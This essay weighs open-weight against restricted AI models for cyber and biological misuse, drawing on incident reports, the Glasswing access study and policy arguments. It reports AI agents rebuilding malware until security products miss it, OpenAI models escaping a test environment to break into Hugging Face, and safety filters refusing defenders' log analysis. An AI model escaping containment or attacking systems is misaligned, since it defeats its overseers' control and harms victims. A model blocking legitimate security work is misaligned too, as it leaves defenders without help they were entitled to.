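Criminals and spies have done considerable damage with models they could not download. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them Ukrainian. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

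Others were ordinary criminals. With AI agents doing nearly all the work, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it also used the agents to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks.

Anthropic could ban these users and pass evidence to the authorities, which nobody can do for a copied model. But its monitoring had serious gaps, and one attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. The company found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, but it can only report the misuse it detects.

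The same monitoring makes comparisons of case counts misleading. Anthropic keeps records of how people use Claude, but GLM-5.2's developer has no record of what someone does with the model in a private warehouse. A higher number of published cases involving closed models could therefore reflect closer monitoring rather than more misuse.

Fear of being watched may also have deterred attackers. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that logging discouraged them from using advanced AI agents until the open-weight GLM-5.2 let them avoid it. He wants many more defenders, and the companies that build their tools, to get the best closed models, even if some attackers also gain access, because attackers now have something nearly as good. He doesn't call for governments to restrict the best models more tightly, and he treats restriction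 as a handicap for defenders.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best example of restriction hurting defenders came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment, rather than criminals using a downloaded model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) lists the break-in among several recent cases in which agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems.

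When Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to help analyze the attack logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Attack logs contain the attacker's commands, so a filter can easily misclassify an investigation as an attack. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also avoided sending sensitive records to another company.

This case directly supports the claim that restriction disarms defenders, and it helps the argument of the July letter's signatories, but it is only one case. The problem came from a filter that couldn't identify the user, and a developer can fix that without publishing any weights. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer less restricted versions of their models to vetted security professionals. But vetting has to happen before an emergency, and a small firm may not have applied by the time it is attacked. An open model was useful to Hugging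 Face because the company could use it without anyone's permission.

The breach also weakens the idea that developers can control a model by keeping it closed. Vetting customers would not have prevented the breach, because the models' own developer was running the test.

### Project Glasswing, a test of early access

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave twelve launch partners early access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing the model to everyone. The partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, were to use it for defensive work on their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May 2026, and about 150 more organizations followed in June. The economist Thomas Mosk used the program to measure the model's effect on the firms that had it.

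Mosk counted the flaws publicly disclosed in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, whoever had found them. The study compares the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from its models throughout. If disclosures at both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in growth after April measures the effect of access. The main equation is:

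log(1 + disclosures) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect allows for lasting differences between firms and the month effect for changes that affected all of them. Access equals 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 disclosures a month each, so this meant about 36 more per firm each month.

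The groups' disclosures had not diverged before the partners got access, and a test using a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect. But the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the partners, and the Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40 percent. That comparison ends in May because the expansion might have given some of the 26 firms access after that, so it leaves out the months with the largest increases.

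The number of high-impact flaws also rose, to about two and a half times its earlier level. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32. The typical wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the increase doesn't seem to have come from firms releasing a backlog of old reports.

Software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but this finding covers only flaws they had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of them undisclosed at the time. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Repair may therefore be the bottleneck, as it was after Heartbleed.

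### Where the outside researchers went

Independent researchers, who often earn rewards for reporting flaws, did not get Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese code. They were no less likely to remain active.

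This is encouraging for distributed defense, because the displaced researchers helped protect software that the program had not reached. But the drop was small, about one flaw every two years for the 981 researchers who had mostly studied Glasswing code, and part of it may continue an earlier trend. Newcomers more than made up for it, so total reports from outsiders to Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

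### Did attackers lose ground?

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 percent. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure. Mosk calls this suggestive rather than established. The three-month fall was not statistically significant when compared with the Chinese firms, and the one-month fall was not significant when compared with the large non-Chinese firms.

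The number of exploited flaws did not change. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7 percent, within three months. If disclosures double to 754 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.9 percent even though no attacks have been prevented. Attackers were not using most of the extra flaws. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but six months is too short to tell.

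As disclosures surged, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Because exploitation is so rare, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. The data also don't show whether customers installed the patches.

These results don't directly support wide release, because Glasswing tested early access for selected defenders. The firms could search their code while attackers lacked the same model, an advantage that wide release removes. GLM-5.3's weights appeared about a month before the study's main period ended, so the results provide very little evidence about what happens when attackers and defenders have similar tools.

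But the study also shows a drawback of limiting access to selected defenders. The excluded Chinese firms include Tenda and TOTOLINK, which make home routers, which botnets like Mirai take over. A restriction meant to keep a dangerous model from rivals may therefore leave routers insecure that botnets later use to attack the partners' own customers.

### Biology

AI helps beginners with written biology problems. In a study published in early 2026, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on security-related biology tasks as those with only the internet. It has been harder to show that AI helps with laboratory work. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus over eight weeks. Of those with AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 percent completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference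 that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A lack of tacit knowledge still seemed to be an obstacle, but AI has improved a great deal since the models tested, so the trial cannot show that today's models are safe.

It isn't clear how far open models trail closed ones in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

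Some people have tried to misuse closed models for biology. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. If somebody made a similar attempt with a downloaded model, no AI company could notice it, and the first warning might have to come from a DNA supplier.

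## How far does the record carry over to AI?

People on both sides of the AI dispute fill the gaps in this short record with analogies. Supporters of wide release usually compare model weights to encryption code, while opponents compare them to uranium or a virus. The choice of analogy matters because governments failed to stop encryption code from spreading but have so far limited nuclear weapons to nine countries.

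### Do weights spread like encryption code?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that export controls work reasonably well on objects that inspectors can trace, such as centrifuges, and badly on files that anyone can copy, such as model weights. Gomes expects restrictions to push people toward unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can see what they are doing. Countries without much computing power would also come to depend more on foreign companies.

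Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned. In another example, American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Neither figure accounts for the people who obeyed the rules, so neither can show that the rules failed.

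In older cases, many people didn't switch to an alternative when their usual option was restricted. When PayPal cut off booters, few of the vDOS customers who had used it moved to Bitcoin. California's count of guns without serial numbers fell by a third, although anyone with a 3D printer could make one. Even the encryption rules kept strong encryption from most ordinary users for years.

Weights also take more hardware to run than encryption code. PGP worked on a home computer, but Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialized AI chips. That gives governments something physical to control, though perhaps not for long. Gomes notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

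Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but would rather govern the hardware. New chips would log large training runs and check in regularly with an oversight body. Existing chips would keep working without these controls for years. To find out how much misuse moves elsewhere when access is restricted, researchers would need to know what people do after a provider refuses or bans them, including how many give up.

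### Whom does withholding delay?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) expresses mathematically the claim that restriction disarms defenders. A lab has built a dual-use model and must decide whether to release it. If the lab withholds the model, a spy agency or criminal organization may still steal it, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital may have none of these options.

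In the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Only people without a substitute gain anything from a release, so a group's expected gain at that point is:

usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

Commey's starting values are illustrations, not estimates. Under them, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it therefore helps defenders more. More generally, withholding a model gives adversaries better access than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

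That doesn't make release the better choice. Suppose that without release, adversaries would wait six months on average to get the model and defenders two years, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of capability to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders. Commey also includes opportunists, who would misuse a free download but would never steal or smuggle a model. Since they have almost no other way to get one, release gives them nearly the model's full value. Older tools give good reason to worry about opportunists. Teenagers rented booters they could never have built, and criminals with little skill copied attack code they barely understood.

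Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by release in 31.3 percent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities. Permanent controlled access came out best in 7.7 percent of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3 percent when they were wider. It also did far better when opportunistic misuse was assumed to be very harmful.

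The model has other limits. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and it takes the harm from an irreversible release as an input instead of estimating it. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, a rival's open release can give both groups a substitute on the same day, as GLM-5.3 did. If most people get their substitute that way, withholding delays attackers and defenders about equally.

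The export rules on encryption support Commey's concern, because they held back ordinary users more than determined ones. DNA screening is evidence against it, because legitimate laboratories have kept buying what they need. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how often providers block legitimate security work. Providers could start recording refusals now.

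### One tool, many targets

A printed gun endangers people near its owner, but a single AI model can help attack organizations worldwide at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry most about power grids and water systems. Some of these systems can't stop for updates, and others run software whose maker has gone out of business. The damage can also outlast the attack. Hackers who made thermostats switch on and off together could burn out transformers that take years to replace.

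Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that broad access will produce a strong collective defense. Zhang makes the familiar point that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and also argues that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems attackers most want to reach. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned toward the view that attackers will have the advantage, at least in the short term.

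The best reply is that a general tool can also defend many targets at once. A model that finds a flaw in a shared software library helps everyone who installs the fix, and Project Glasswing suggests that this can happen on a large scale. Criminals who attack in bulk also usually need more than one success, because their proceeds have to cover the cost of all their attempts. But cheap AI weakens that protection by reducing the cost of each attempt.

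WannaCry supports both sides, since one leaked exploit spread worldwide and one researcher stopped most of the outbreak. The pace is different now. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, and the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and GLM-5.3's release was almost long enough for Kenna's customers to fix three quarters of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products. But at a steady pace, they would have fixed only about a tenth of their flaws in Linux and SAP products in that time.

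Whether AI capabilities improve faster than defenders can fix vulnerabilities depends on the system. Researchers could compare the two speeds for hospitals, factories, home routers and other systems, which would be more useful than arguing about a single offense-defense balance for all of cybersecurity.

### When one success is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial (white balls), and some have been mixed (gray). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, banning the materials would have been almost impossible and many cities would have been destroyed.

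According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes fundamentally. At present, police can't reliably stop every small group that tries to cause harm, no institution can make states cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

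A technology that is hard to use can still threaten civilization if a single use does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same group could make a germ that kills billions in that time, the first group to succeed might end civilization.

If 1,000 people could make and release such a germ, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one release within a decade would be about 63 percent. If 100,000 people could do it, a release would be practically certain, and halving the share who wanted to would make almost no difference. Good community norms can't solve this problem, because they would have to reach everyone.

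No older tool offers a fair test of whether distributed defense can contain the misuse of AI. Made-to-order DNA comes closest, but its clean record may only mean that few capable people have tried to misuse it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe with open models as evidence of safety.

Skeptics can reply that there may be no "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and that AI weights may not qualify even if such technologies exist. Bostrom considers the existence of a black ball an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. An AI model can supply instructions, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax suggests.

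Bostrom's general remedy is extreme surveillance, enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, and he deliberately sets aside most of its drawbacks. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesizer. Researchers can test such chokepoints by sending suppliers disguised orders, and they can repeat laboratory trials with beginners as AI models improve. Neither test would measure how many people want to cause a catastrophe.

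### Control the spread, or prepare for it?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that dual-use technology should spread widely if it favors defenders, but not if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. For AI they propose three kinds of control:

- Governments would track advanced chips, which could shut themselves down if smuggled.
- Labs would protect their weights from terrorists and rogue employees.
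- AI companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests and give verified researchers wider access.

They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They don't try to keep models from rival superpowers, because security that strict would drive away the foreign researchers that American labs depend on.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier but doubts that nonproliferation controls can last. Governments can monitor the most advanced models because training them takes huge computing clusters. But terrorists can use a less advanced model if it is good enough, and the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple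 of years. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes that governments and companies use the adaptation buffer to prepare. They could build defensive software with the best models, stockpile protective equipment, develop broader vaccines and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that labs delay open releases and that researchers detect dangerous abilities earlier, for instance by testing whether a model helps beginners.

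Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to make society more resilient, though Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely. Their remaining disagreement with Toner is mostly about how long controls can hold and how intrusive they would become. The kit-gun case supports controls while misusers still need a few sellers, and the AK-47 case shows how controls fail once many factories make the product. Regularly tracking the cheapest hardware that can run a model with a particular dangerous ability would show how fast AI is moving from the first situation to the second.

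A buffer also has to be long enough for the defenders who need it. In Commey's model, early access helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, one year of early access succeeds 11 percent of the time. Unlimited early access would hardly do better, because adversaries can find a substitute without waiting for the release.

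History gives little reason to expect that people will use the time well. Governments were slow to prepare for drones and to require DNA screening, and Ukraine moved fast only while under attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made resilience a separate research priority because prevention had gaps. It estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the work too hard, to avoid catastrophic attacks.

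The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would tie release decisions to how much harm a society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. Printed guns illustrate this, since they add more danger in Britain than in the United States. But model weights reach every country on the day of release, so a threshold that suits a well-prepared country leaves less prepared ones exposed.

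Özcan and colleagues propose making models more open only as developers demonstrate that the models are safe. Zhang quotes an objection from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian lawmakers that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

### Waiting for a small disaster

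In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander favors letting the advocates of open models try their approach. He argues that voters resist preparing for a threat but react strongly, sometimes excessively, once it does some damage. If criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in losses, he expects governments to ban such models long before the internet collapses. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political support and probably fail.

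Alexander extends the argument to biology. The median death toll of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would panic and impose controls.

Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attack between a small improvement in AI and an enormous one. If serious attempts occur once every five years on average and the interval lasts one year, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is 82 percent. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. With two attempts a year, that chance falls to about 14 percent. He also expects hacking alone to alarm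 people enough to serve as a warning.

The older cases support only part of this. Visible harm led to action against kit guns and deepfakes, but it took years. The main federal rule on kits came about five years after police began finding the guns in large numbers, and Congress acted on deepfakes nearly three years after the release of Stable Diffusion. A Guardian reporter exposed weak DNA screening in 2006, and the United States still has no law that requires every supplier to screen. Even NotPetya did not lead to a general ban on publishing exploits. Researchers could measure the delay between visible harm and action across many technologies and compare it with how fast AI is developing.

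A ban after the first disaster can't recall the model that caused it. This may be tolerable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use newer models to repair the flaws that an old one finds. The problem is worse in biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a patch does to reach a browser.

### Who would control the restricted models?

Any restriction gives someone the power to decide who may use a model. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that closed models are unsafe for dissidents, because governments can demand users' queries from the company and spies can steal them. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack a bank card to pay for an account. A downloaded model avoids both problems.

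An episode in June 2026 supports the wider concern about gatekeepers. When Anthropic first released Fable 5, it secretly switched users to a weaker model if it suspected them of distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Critics saw this as an attempt to hamper open-source research, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic apologized and began telling users when it switched them.

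On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. An order like this couldn't have switched off a model that people had already downloaded.

Encryption is the closest precedent for AI. When Britain demanded access to Apple's cloud backups, ordinary users lost a protection because one company controlled it. No single company controlled the design of the printed guns that rebels in Myanmar fought with, but the downside was much greater than with encryption because criminals could use the design too.

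However, open weights don't spread power evenly. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent, according to figures in Gomes. A secret police force can also download the same model as a dissident. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the AI assistants activists need. Alexander sympathizes with people who want to own their AI instead of depending on a company, but he thinks there are other, harder ways to protect that independence.

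Controls on hardware could also concentrate power. Gomes warns that governments could use them to shut down research or businesses they dislike. Gomes would require that several parties approve any shutdown, that each decision be logged publicly, and that the rules expire unless renewed.

A narrow restriction, such as one on expert virology, would hurt dissidents much less than a general one, because they don't need virology to plan a protest. But a narrow restriction is harder to apply if the same general model is good at both. AI companies already publish how often governments ask for user data. If they also published how often they refuse legitimate users or cut off whole countries, it would be easier to compare the harm done by gatekeepers with the misuse they prevent.
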